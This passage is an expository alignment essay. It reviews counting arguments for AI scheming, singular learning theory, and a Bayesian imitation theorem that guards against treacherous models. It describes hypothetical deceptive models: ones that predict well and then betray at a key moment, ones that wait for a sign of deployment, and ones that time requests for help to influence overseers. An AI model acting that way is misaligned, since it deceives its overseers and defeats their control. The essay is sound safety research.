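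Carlsmith does find what he calls the "hazy" counting argument persuasive. He reasons that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer, so we should give the possibility substantial weight unless we have a good reason to expect otherwise. He admits that this is informal, but an argument of this kind accounts for a decent part of his estimate that a capable, goal-directed model that understands its situation and has had ordinary training has about a 25% chance of being a schemer.

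The dictionary behind the strict argument treats training as a draw from the models that fit the training data, with each model equally likely. The conclusion follows from that dictionary and the count. But the dictionary is a factual hypothesis about gradient descent, and it doesn't specify what counts as one model.

### What are we counting?

A simple network might have two parameters, $a$ and $b$, each either 0 or 1. It ignores its input and outputs 1 if $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The network can express only two functions, "always 0" and "always 1", and three of its four parameter settings give "always 0".

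| Assumption | Probability of "always 0" | Probability of "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Both functions are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All four settings are equally likely | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Each parameter is 1 with probability 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

The last row is closest to how real training starts, because developers draw the initial weights from a distribution they chose. *My impression of singular learning theory* compares parameter settings to microstates in physics. Many settings of a network can give the same function, just as many arrangements of the molecules in a gas have the same temperature and pressure.

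Under the principle of indifference, we treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favor any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. In an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 meter. If every side length is equally likely, half of the cubes have sides shorter than half a meter. If every volume is equally likely, only an eighth do, because a cube with half-meter sides has a volume of one eighth of a cubic meter.

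### The parallel argument about overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) applies the same reasoning to whether trained networks generalize or overfit, a question whose answer we know. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function. A network that overfits, meaning it fits its training data but fails on new data, can do almost anything outside the training set. By this reasoning, there are "more" networks that overfit, so we should expect training to produce one.

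Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. The examples leave the answers to the other 99,999,008 problems open, so about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions fit the training data perfectly. Almost none of these functions get even half of the other problems right, but the network generalized to new problems.

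Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can express the bad functions. Goldstein's team deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data. These networks classified the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing scores 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though bad networks lay close by in parameter space. Wider networks, which can express more functions, also usually generalize better than narrow ones.

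Gradient descent doesn't draw uniformly from the functions that fit the data, so a counting argument that assumes it does is unsound. Belrose and Pope go further and reject the principle of indifference altogether. They say that almost every argument for taking scheming seriously depends on that principle, and they put the probability that future systems will spontaneously scheme at perhaps 0.1% or less.

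The 0.1% figure doesn't follow from the failure of the counting argument. Refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it, but a probability that low needs either evidence against scheming or a low starting probability. They briefly offer some evidence, such as that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer would have to change its behavior sharply on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape.

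Belrose and Pope also question whether we should count goals at all. The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle of indifference only to the variables that explain the others. Goals would qualify if a model had a separate "goal slot" that drove the rest of its behavior. Belrose and Pope instead expect a trained network to have a collection of habits triggered by different situations, and they regard "goal" as a label that people apply to the resulting behavior. Carlsmith replied that explicit goals do help explain what people do. For example, someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there. He argued that a model that plans as well as people do would have goals in that sense too. Counting goals can't settle this dispute because it is about how a trained network produces its behavior.

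### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, whose earlier talk on deceptive alignment included a counting argument, agreed that counting functions is a mistake. He said that his own arguments were about algorithms, which we can picture as programs. To see why this matters, suppose every program has 20 bits and the training data are points on a straight line. Drawing the line takes 5 bits, and the other 15 have no effect, so they can be anything. Memorizing the points takes 12 bits, and the other 8 determine the program's output everywhere else.

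| Way of fitting the points | Functions | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the line | 1 | 32,768 |
| Memorize the points | 256 | 256 |

Functions that memorize outnumber the line by 256 to 1, but programs that compute the line outnumber programs that memorize by 128 to 1. A counting argument over programs therefore correctly predicts generalization here, so the overfitting argument doesn't refute it.

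In the comments on the essay, Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, points out that counting programs amounts to measuring simplicity. "The goal is", followed by random bits, is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness". Suppose a sincere goal takes up $k$ bits that a schemer can leave free, and scheming takes $s$ extra bits of machinery for planning and deceiving. The ratio of schemers to sincere models is then $2^{k-s}$. With $k=10$, the odds are 64 to 1 in favor of a schemer if $s=4$, and 16 to 1 against if $s=14$.

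Nobody has measured either number, and much of the disagreement is about how large they are. Carlsmith thinks $k$ may be small because any capable model needs detailed concepts of honesty and reward, so a sincere model only has to point to the right one. Byrnes thinks $s$ is small for a powerful AI, because it will already have learned to plan and to model people. He accepts that deception takes extra computation at runtime, which program length doesn't measure, but suspects that this is only slight evidence against scheming. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning substantially outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal.

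Counting programs is also a stand-in for counting network weights. Hubinger said he would happily count over the real parameter space, but that nobody understands it well enough to do so effectively. Critics replied that it is then an open empirical question whether more weight settings lead to scheming than to sincerity.

Carlsmith replied that when one counting argument fails, we can infer little about the next unless we know why it failed. Suppose Bob's town has far more movie theaters than golf courses, but we learn that he spent Saturday playing golf. We can infer little from this about where he had dinner. If networks avoid overfitting because gradient descent favors simple functions, the same bias toward simplicity might favor schemers.

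There is some evidence about goals, though. Another commenter cites a video-game agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than to the coin. Moving the coin in about 2% of the training episodes fixed this, although countless strange goals would have fitted those episodes equally well. Byrnes replies that such an agent is far too simple to scheme. An agent that could scheme would have a reason to collect the coin whatever its goal, so moving the coin wouldn't reveal the goal.

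The first two steps of the counting argument still hold as a conditional claim. If scheming is a good way to gain power, then many different goals would lead a model to perform well in training. To turn that into a probability, we need to know how likely gradient training is to produce each possible model.

### Does gradient descent sample from a posterior?

Developers usually train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of data. The estimates are noisy, so if the learning rate stays constant, the weights keep jittering around a minimum of the loss. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) shows that the distribution of these jittering weights can approximate a Bayesian posterior if we choose the learning rate, the batch size and any rescaling of the gradient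 appropriately.

Suppose the average loss over 1,000 data points is $w^2/2$. With a flat prior, the posterior for $w$ has a variance of 1/1,000. Suppose also that the noise in each gradient estimate has a variance of 1. A step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta$ and adds noise with variance $\eta^2$, so the variance of $w$ settles at

$$\frac{\eta^2}{1-(1-\eta)^2} = \frac{\eta}{2-\eta}.$$

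With $\eta = 0.002$ this is almost exactly 0.001, which matches the posterior. With $\eta = 0.02$ it is ten times too large. If a second weight had gradient noise with a variance of 4, it would need a learning rate of about 0.0005, so no single rate would match the posterior for both weights.

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) gives the corresponding condition for a whole network. SGD follows the equation of a standard sampling method if the gradient noise has the same strength in every direction and everywhere in weight space. If the noise also has the right overall strength, SGD samples from the posterior. The chance of finding the weights near a particular minimum would then be proportional to the total posterior probability around it, so a wide minimum would be more likely than an equally deep narrow one. In real networks,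 the noise generally varies with direction and position.

A good match between training and sampling around one minimum would be weak evidence about scheming, because a sincere model and a schemer would presumably have quite different weights. A sampler visits two separate regions in the right proportions only if it crosses between them many times, and a training run may never cross.

Mingard and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the broader claim directly. For a range of network designs and datasets, they compared how often SGD ended at each function that fitted the training data with that function's posterior probability, which is the chance that a network with randomly drawn weights expresses the function, given that the network fits the training data. The two correlated "remarkably well", and the posterior strongly favored simple functions with low error. The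 smaller differences that remained depended on training settings.

This is the best evidence for the dictionary, but it supports a different version from the one in the strict counting argument. Training resembles a draw from randomly chosen weights, which makes some functions enormously more likely than others. The correlation is strong, but it covers such a huge range of probabilities that any one of them could still be off by a large factor. Mingard and colleagues also identify a function by its outputs on a set of test inputs, so their experiment can't distinguish a schemer from a sincere model that gives the same outputs on those inputs.

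### The free energy formula

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory studies which regions of parameter space an exact Bayesian learner favors as it gets more data. "Singular" refers to models like the AND network, in which many parameter settings can give the same function and the standard large-sample approximations fail.

Let $\varphi(w)$ be the prior over weights and $L_n(w)$ the average loss on $n$ data points. The free energy of a region of parameter space is

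$$F_n = -\log Z_n, \qquad Z_n = \int \varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}\,dw,$$

where the integral covers the region. $Z_n$ is proportional to the region's posterior probability, so regions with low free energy are the probable ones. With a lot of data, according to Watanabe's formula as given in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026),

$$F_n \approx nL_n(w_0) + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n.$$

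- The first term is the total loss at $w_0$, the best setting in the region. It grows fastest, so with enough data, fitting well matters most.
- The learning coefficient $\lambda$ describes how quickly the set of nearly optimal settings shrinks as we require a closer fit. In an ordinary statistical model with $d$ parameters it is $d/2$, and redundant parameters make it smaller.
- The multiplicity $m$ is a smaller correction for places where several sets of optimal settings cross.

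We can see $\lambda$ and $m$ in a continuous version of the AND network, which outputs the product $w_1w_2$ of two weights between −1 and 1. The table gives the share of all settings whose output is close to a target:

| Required closeness | Target 0 | Target 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.6% | 0.69% | 8 |
| 0.0001 | 0.10% | 0.0069% | 15 |

Both shares shrink roughly in proportion to the allowed distance from the target, which is the square root of the squared error, so $\lambda$ is 1/2 for both targets. Without redundancy, two weights would give $\lambda = 1$. For the target 0, either weight can be zero, so the optimal settings form a cross. The extra room around its center makes $m=2$ instead of 1, which is why the ratio rises.

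In larger networks, the formula predicts sudden changes. Suppose a simple solution has $\lambda=10$ and an average loss 0.01 higher than that of a complex solution with $\lambda=50$. With 1,000 data points, the higher loss adds 10 to the simple solution's free energy relative to the complex one's, while its lower $\lambda$ subtracts $40\log 1000 \approx 276$, so the posterior overwhelmingly favors the simple solution. With 100,000 points, the two figures are 1,000 and 461, so the posterior favors the complex solution. The switch happens at about 43,000 points.

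If a schemer and a sincere model have the same training loss, then $\lambda$ mostly determines which one the posterior favors. *Patterning* (2026), which uses $\lambda$ as a target for choosing training data, makes the same claim about algorithms with equal loss. With a million data points, a difference of 2 in $\lambda$ would make the odds about $10^{12}$ to 1. For a Bayesian learner, $\lambda$ replaces an arbitrary count with a well-defined quantity. But the formula doesn't give $\lambda$ for either model, so anyone using it in an argument about scheming would have to measure or derive both values.

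### Does a low learning coefficient mean a simple function?

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize, even if we accept that they learn like Bayesians. Skalse, a co-author of the SGD experiments with Mingard, is not worried about the gap between gradient descent and Bayesian sampling. The objection is that many settings can share a function without that function being simple. Skalse's example is a polynomial with 15 parameters:

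$$f(x) = \theta_1 + \theta_2\theta_3\,x + \theta_4\theta_5\theta_6\,x^2 + \theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}\,x^3 + \theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}\,x^4$$

The polynomials $1$, $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and $x^4$ all fit the single data point $x=1, y=1$. Skalse claims that $x^4$ has the lowest learning coefficient, because so many parameter settings express it, and that the learner will therefore prefer it to simpler answers.

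Daniel Murfet, who works on the theory, wasn't sure that the example does this, and a calculation suggests that it doesn't. As in the AND network, a product of several weights is close to 0 more often than it is close to 1. If we measure how many settings come close to each polynomial, $\lambda$ is 5/2 for all five, but the multiplicity falls from 11 for the constant to 7 for $x^4$, so more settings come close to the constant than to any of the others.

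The objection works after a small change to the model. If we replace the last coefficient with 1 minus the product, the model can still express the same polynomials, but now $x^4$ has multiplicity 11 and the constant has 7. We can't tell from the free energy formula which of the two models resembles a neural network. Murfet granted this general point and explained that $\lambda$ measures how hard a function is to represent in a particular model, not how simple the function is in itself.

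Murfet also separated two questions about generalization. One is how a model with more parameters than data points can generalize at all, and he thinks the theory comes close to answering it. The other is why neural networks in particular generalize well on real data, and he agreed that the theory doesn't yet answer that. He had met people who thought it did, and accepted that some introductions to the theory had encouraged the mistake. Liam Carroll, who wrote one called "Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor", defended the title as a way to get attention when almost nobody knew the theory. In a comment, Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, proposed starting Skalse's essay with a table that compares what people want from the theory with its current results.

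Skalse's own explanation relies on the map from weights to functions. If we draw a network's weights at random, the chance of getting a particular function falls exponentially with its complexity, roughly as $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes it. SGD behaves approximately like such a draw, restricted to weights that fit the data, so it tends to find simple functions, and these tend to generalize. If this is right, the odds of scheming again depend on program lengths like $k$ and $s$.

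### From the posterior to a training run

We can also write the free energy exactly, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* does:

$$F_n = \mathbb{E}\big[nL_n(w)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(\text{posterior}\,\|\,\text{prior}\big),$$

where the average is over the posterior. This is the KL-penalized objective from the previous section with loss in place of reward, and the posterior is the distribution that minimizes it. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), this becomes the statement that "a neural network during training is consistently trying to minimize the free-energy".

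That is an added claim, because free energy is a property of a distribution or a region, whereas a network in training has one setting of its weights at a time. SGD changes those weights using gradients of the loss, and $\lambda$ doesn't appear in the calculation. The formula doesn't prove that regions with a low $\lambda$ are easier for SGD to find, though they may well be because they are larger.

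Progress is also measured differently in the two subjects. In the formula, $n$ is the number of data points, while a training run often makes many passes over a fixed dataset. In grokking, for example, a network first memorizes its training data and much later, with no new data, starts to generalize. The posterior doesn't change during this time because the data doesn't. It might explain why the network ends up at the general solution, but explaining the delay requires looking at the dynamics of training.

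*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) is more careful about this step. It extends the free energy formula to policies learned by reinforcement learning, replacing loss with regret (the reward a policy misses compared with the best one). The theorem concerns a generalized posterior. The paper interprets it as predicting that real training should move in stages from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. We can test this by estimating $\lambda$ during a run and checking whether it rises as regret falls.

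The theory's approximations are another source of error. Dmitry Vaintrob writes in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the formula describes Bayesian learning exactly only as the amount of data goes to infinity. With finite data, the errors could be very large, perhaps exponential in the number of parameters. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, still treats it as a central open question whether this geometry predicts what gradient descent selects.

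Vaintrob also thinks that many people underestimate the difference between SGD and sampling. In reply to Skalse, he pointed out that networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) sometimes memorize the answers even though a general solution exists. Skalse answered that memorizing has some posterior probability, so a sampler would sometimes do it too, and asked whether networks memorize more often than a sampler would. Comparing those two rates is the right test of the dictionary. To run this test for scheming, researchers would need a task on which some training runs produce schemers and others don't, and a way to tell the two apart that doesn't rely on their behavior in training.

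## A theorem on Bayesian imitation restated as a solution to inner alignment

Even if training were Bayesian and a learner kept an exact posterior over every model that might explain its data, some of those models could be treacherous, meaning that they predict well until a wrong prediction would do the most damage. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that limits what such models can do. The learner copies the choices of a person, called the demonstrator, and asks that person to choose when its leading models disagree.

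### How the imitator chooses

The imitator starts with a list of policies that the demonstrator might be following. Each policy gives a probability for every action after any history, and each has a prior weight. Every step then goes like this:

1. The imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. It ranks the policies by weight. It keeps a policy if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it.
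3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept policy gives, and takes the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose a clerk pays or holds invoices, and the imitator has three models of the clerk, the first of which is exactly right:

| Model | Weight | Chance of paying a routine invoice | Chance of paying a fraudulent invoice |
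|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Treacherous | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 |

With $\alpha = 0.01$, the imitator keeps all three models. It pays a routine invoice with probability 0.7, holds it with probability 0.1 and asks the clerk with probability 0.2. The clerk's answers gradually reduce the cautious model's weight, and the imitator drops that model once it has less than 1% of the total. The other two models agree about routine invoices, so the imitator then stops asking about them.

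Then a fraudulent invoice arrives. The accurate model gives paying it a probability of 0, and the treacherous model gives holding it a probability of 0. The lowest probability for each action is therefore 0, so the imitator is certain to ask the clerk, who chooses to hold the invoice. Since the treacherous model gave that choice a probability of 0, its weight drops to 0 and stays there.

The treacherous model can make the imitator ask the clerk, but as long as the imitator keeps the accurate model, the imitator never takes an action on its own, such as paying an invoice, with a higher probability than the clerk would. If we include the times when the clerk chooses, an action's total probability is at most $1+q$ times what it would be with the clerk alone, where $q$ is the probability of asking. At first, for example, the imitator and the clerk together hold 12% of routine invoices ($0.1 +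 0.2\cdot 0.1$), while the clerk alone would hold 10%.

### What the theorems guarantee

This protection depends on keeping the true model. Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator keeps it forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is the true model's prior weight. For the clerk, this bound is 98%. It holds because, when the data come from the true model, the inverse of that model's posterior weight doesn't rise on average, so it seldom climbs from $1/w$ to $1/\alpha$.

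Another theorem limits the asking. If $q_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and there are $A$ possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t q_t^3\Big] \;\le\; \frac{A}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

The right-hand side is finite, so questions have to become rare, but they need not stop. For instance, if $q_t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the expected number of questions would be infinite.

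For a run of fixed length, the main theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that an unwanted event happens while the imitator still keeps the true model. The bound goes to zero as the event's probability under the demonstrator goes to zero. The theorem doesn't cover runs in which the true model drops out, so for our clerk the overall bound on the probability of an unwanted event can't be lower than 2%. A smaller $\alpha$ would lower that figure but allow many more questions.

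The constants are so large that, with our clerk's numbers and 1,000 invoices, the main theorem is uninformative unless the event's probability under the clerk is below about $10^{-21{,}000}$. For a run this short, we get a better bound by doubling the probability at every step, since $2^{1000}$ is only about $10^{301}$. Cohen and colleagues call the cubic dependence on $\alpha$ "unfortunate" and don't know whether it can be improved.

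In practice the imitator may do far better than the theorem guarantees. In the paper's simulation, a travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The imitator had 531,441 models of the agent, and a client would quit on strong evidence that the choices didn't match their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, with roughly 12,000 requests in each, the imitator queried the agent an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubes is about $2\times 10^{50}$.

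### If the true model is missing

The most important assumption, called realizability, is that one of the imitator's models is exactly right. Suppose the clerk still pays 90% of routine invoices, but the only honest model on the list predicts 80%. A treacherous model predicts 90% but would pay the fraudulent invoice. Both models start with equal weight.

The treacherous model now gains slightly whenever the clerk pays an invoice. The honest model gains more when the clerk holds one, but that happens only a tenth of the time, so on average the treacherous model gains. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the imitator will drop the honest model after about 125 answers on average, which takes about 1,250 invoices because it asks about one routine invoice in ten. It will then have only the treacherous model and will pay the fraudulent invoice without asking.

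Cohen and colleagues say that realizability is infeasible in many real contexts. They suggest the imitator may still be safe if the best approximation to the demonstrator is safe. But in our example, the treacherous model is the best approximation on every invoice seen so far.

One response is to use hypotheses that make weaker claims. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches mathematical theories of alignment, has developed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) gives the example of a sequence of bits in which the odd-numbered bits are hard to predict. A Bayesian who is sure that these bits are fair coin flips will be wrong if only a third of them are 1s, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can allow for both cases. Kosoy expects this approach to handle demonstrators that no single model captures.

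The theorems have other conditions too:

- Someone must set $\alpha$ below the true model's prior weight, which nobody knows. Cohen and colleagues can offer no general guidance on estimating it.
- The imitator must compute the posterior. Limiting the list to programs that run in linear time makes this possible in principle, but not practical.
- For the results about events, the world and the demonstrator must respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Cohen and colleagues call this fairness.

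### From treacherous model to mesa-optimizer

Michael Cohen presented the work to alignment researchers in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). The theorems don't mention mesa-optimizers, so the post's title depends on translating their terms into those of inner alignment. Rohin Shah spelled out the translation in the comments: Bayesian updating is an optimization procedure that selects models, those models can themselves be optimizers, and the procedure might select the wrong one.

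This restatement preserves much of the result. The bound covers every model on the list, whether or not it searches for anything, so we don't have to settle what counts as search. The restatement also shows that the problem doesn't depend on neural networks or gradient descent, because even a perfect Bayesian can give weight to a model with goals of its own.

Evan Hubinger objected that Cohen had assumed the whole problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew the objection after Shah explained that the Bayesian learner stood for the training process, not the trained model. The mathematics is the same under either reading, but it is relevant to inner alignment only if the learner stands for the training process.

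Koen Holtman, another commenter, tested the claim with a hard case in which ten billion models are equally likely and only one is right. With $\alpha = 1/10{,}000$, the imitator keeps 10,000 of them, and the right one is almost certainly not among them. If all the others act against the operator at the same moment, nothing stops them. With $\alpha$ below one in ten billion, the imitator keeps every model and asks for help instead. Holtman then agreed that the approach provably works if $\alpha$ is small enough, but had some reservations about what "inner alignment" covers.

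The added claim is mostly in the title, which readers will probably take to be about the systems companies actually train. The post says that eliminating mesa-optimizers in practice may not be easy, and Cohen wrote in the comments that he claimed a solution only "in theory", for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

Some of the disagreement was about what "inner alignment" should mean. Hubinger thought most of the danger came from having no worst-case guarantees for deep learning, and wanted the term to refer to that. Kosoy called this unfair, since the lack of a good theory of deep learning is a broader problem. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, added that networks can fail on new inputs without containing any inner agent, so using one term for both problems would hide the difference. The theorem solves an idealized version of the problem as Kosoy defined it, but doesn't address the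 main difficulty under Hubinger's definition.

### Neural networks lack the error bounds

Cohen acknowledged that the main obstacle is neural networks' lack of error bounds. The method works because Bayesian inference has them. He suggested that future systems might use learning algorithms that do too.

Kosoy was more hopeful about existing methods. She expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian inference, meaning it needs little more data than a Bayesian with a suitably broad prior. If so, researchers may be able to prove bounds on how much data networks need, and add a rule that makes a network ask when it is unsure. She suggested training networks from different random starting points and checking whether they agree.

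Hubinger replied that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, and Vlad Mikulik raised a similar worry about correlated errors. Suppose each training run has a 10% chance of producing a safe model. If the runs are independent, 44 of them have a 99% chance of producing at least one safe model. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 10% however many runs there are. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Abram Demski thinks the second case is closer to the truth, because our uncertainty is mostly about whether a training method is safe at all.

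Kosoy also proposed training a network on artificial worlds, rewarding it for accurate predictions but not for asking. Hubinger answered that a network trained this way might not pursue that reward, which is the inner alignment problem again. A deceptive model could also wait for a sign that training was over, such as news that someone had factored a famous 2,048-bit number. Kosoy replied that if the real world is a typical draw from the artificial ones, the model can't tell training from deployment. This again assumes realizability, which Hubinger doubted would hold for a useful system.

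### How many questions?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, asked how many questions the method would require. If there are many treacherous models, each of which misbehaves on a different decision, the imitator can't tell in advance which decisions are safe, so it may need a separate question to eliminate each model.

Kosoy sketched a simpler algorithm for a demonstrator who never acts at random. Let $\delta$ be a lower limit on the true model's prior weight and $\varepsilon$ an upper limit on the combined weight of all treacherous models. The algorithm asks only when the models on the two sides of a yes-or-no choice differ in weight by less than $\varepsilon$ and neither side is empty. The number of questions is then roughly

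$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

At first, each question eliminates about half of the remaining weight, which gives the logarithm. Once only about $\varepsilon$ of the weight is left, each question still eliminates at least one model of weight at least $\delta$, which gives the ratio.

If treacherous models have ten times the true model's weight, this takes few questions. But Christiano pointed out that a model might be a trillion bits long, so it wouldn't be surprising if the intended model needed 100 bits more than a treacherous one. The ratio could then be $2^{100}$, and asking that many questions would take about 40 trillion years at a billion per second.

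Cohen expected the ratio to be small because a treacherous model has to predict what the demonstrator would do and also compute when to betray, so the part that makes the prediction should be simpler than the whole. Christiano replied that a part can be longer than the program that contains it, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it.

### Manipulation in the universal prior

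Christiano's concern goes back to an argument from 2016 that also uses a Bayesian learner, but as a warning. The learner has the Solomonoff or universal prior, which covers every computable hypothesis and favors short programs. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells with a few simple rules, shows how much complexity such a program can produce.
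2. In some of these universes, intelligent beings may evolve.
3. Those beings may want to influence other universes, and may realize that someone there is using the universal prior to make decisions.
4. They could then arrange for their own universe to output accurate predictions of that person's data, followed by a false prediction at an important moment.

This works only if the manipulators' program has enough weight compared with the honest one. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) explains how it might. The universal prior doesn't favor data that come from a computer or a living observer, so an honest program needs bits to specify where in the universe the data come from. Manipulators would simulate only places where someone makes decisions, so their program wouldn't need bits for part of that description.

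Suppose both programs need 300 bits for their laws of physics, but the honest one needs 100 bits to locate the data and the manipulators' needs only 90. The manipulators' program then starts with about 1,000 times the weight of the honest one. Nobody knows the real numbers. Wyeth also notes that the argument works only if the manipulators' universe is simple, produces life fairly early and has plenty of computing power, and if its inhabitants care about influencing other universes. He doesn't find the argument logically flawed, but guesses that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

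Error bounds alone may not exclude mesa-optimizers. Under the log-loss guarantee, a Bayesian with this prior loses at most 400 bits more in total than the honest 400-bit program, but the errors can happen at any time, and a manipulator may need only one. Readers of Wyeth's post argued about this point, and one said they might pay $400 for an explanation of why error bounds would exclude mesa-optimizers. Cohen's imitator is designed to address the timing by querying the demonstrator when its models disagree.

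No computer can run the exact universal prior. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) finds a tension between two standard defenses of the prior: that the choice of programming language stops mattering as data accumulate, and that we can use computable approximations. A result about the exact prior therefore needs to be checked again for any approximation, and a neural network is at best a very loose approximation.

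Christiano nevertheless extended the worry to networks. *Better priors as a safety problem* argues that fitting a network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, which makes networks generalize in ways we wouldn't endorse. But a network has nowhere near enough computing power to simulate a universe until life evolves, so the original argument doesn't apply directly, and the claim about networks needs a separate reason to expect manipulative models. Hubinger, commenting on Demski's prospectus, thought that a network's prior might be malign even if the universal prior isn't, and wasn't sure the two questions were closely related.

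### What a proof should deliver

Demski wanted arguments that a catastrophe, or at least an intentional one, is very unlikely. He saw the lack of any such argument as the core of the inner alignment problem. He complained that people instead try to rebut the stories that illustrate the danger, such as the analogy with evolution. Showing that one story doesn't apply to a system doesn't guarantee that the system is safe.

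A proof also needs a precise definition of what it excludes, and "internal search" is too vague. Demski calls a definition tight if it covers everything dangerous, even if it also covers some harmless things. "Any error on new data" is tight, because a betrayal is an error on new data. But a guarantee that errors are rare isn't enough if a model can choose when to make them, so he suggests weighting errors by their importance.

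He also considers excluding mesa-optimizers by favoring simple models. This would work if mesa-optimizers were always more complex than harmless models, but nobody knows how to prove that. Like Byrnes, he points out that a model may already have to represent goals and planning to predict people. Penalizing slow programs doesn't clearly help either, since a model could spread the calculations for a betrayal over a long period.

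By these standards, the imitation theorem has the right form. It bounds the probability of unwanted events and doesn't need a definition of search. Demski objects to its assumptions. He estimates that finding an exact model of a person, even one whose behavior is completely deterministic, would mean considering at least $10^{100}$ hypotheses. Because there is no useful limit on how long a treacherous model may wait, we also can't keep the imitator in a safe place until it has finished learning.

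The objection he considers decisive is that treacherous models still control when the imitator asks. They could make a self-driving car ask for help just as it needs to swerve, or time questions to influence the people who answer them. The fairness condition assumes this away by requiring that asking not affect what happens next. Kosoy replied that she would use such a system to help design a second, better system rather than to drive a car, because delays matter less in design work. This answers the car example, but not the worry about influencing people.

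### Later work on Bayesian imitators

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced systems trained to imitate people are unlikely to cause human extinction. They reject six opposing arguments, including Christiano's from 2016 and the 2019 argument about deceptive alignment by Hubinger and colleagues. The 2021 theorems can support this conclusion only for imitators that meet the theorems' assumptions, so the case for ordinary networks needs other arguments.

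*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen et al., 2025) shows that the KL penalty can't reliably control an advanced agent if the original model is a Bayesian imitation of a trusted person.

This could happen with our clerk. Suppose the treacherous model still has 1% of the weight when the fraudulent invoice arrives. The Bayesian average assigns probability 0.01 to paying it, so an agent that always pays has a KL divergence of only $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ from the average. Its divergence from the real clerk, who would never pay, would be infinite. Cohen and his co-authors also fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the problem matters in practice, though they considered the systems of the time too weak to show the full failure. They propose replacing the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

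## Natural selection restated as Bayesian updating and as model training

When Cohen and colleagues' imitator updates its weights, models that predict the demonstrator well gain weight and the others lose it. This resembles natural selection, and it exactly matches the simplest mathematical model of selection. Writers on AI risk also compare evolution with the training of a neural network. That comparison is much looser, and what we conclude from it depends on which parts of evolution we match with which parts of training.

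### One formula for selection and updating

The discrete replicator equation describes a population whose types reproduce at different rates. Let $x_i$ be the share of type $i$, and let its fitness $w_i$ be the average number of descendants that each member leaves. The type's share in the next generation is on the left, and Bayes' rule for hypotheses $H_i$ and evidence $E$ is on the right:

$$x_i' = \frac{x_i\,w_i}{\sum_k x_k\,w_k} \qquad\qquad P(H_i\mid E) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(E\mid H_i)}{\sum_k P(H_k)\,P(E\mid H_k)}$$

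Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently pointed out that natural selection and Bayesian updating have the same form. Population shares correspond to prior probabilities, fitness to likelihood, and the shares after selection to posterior probabilities.

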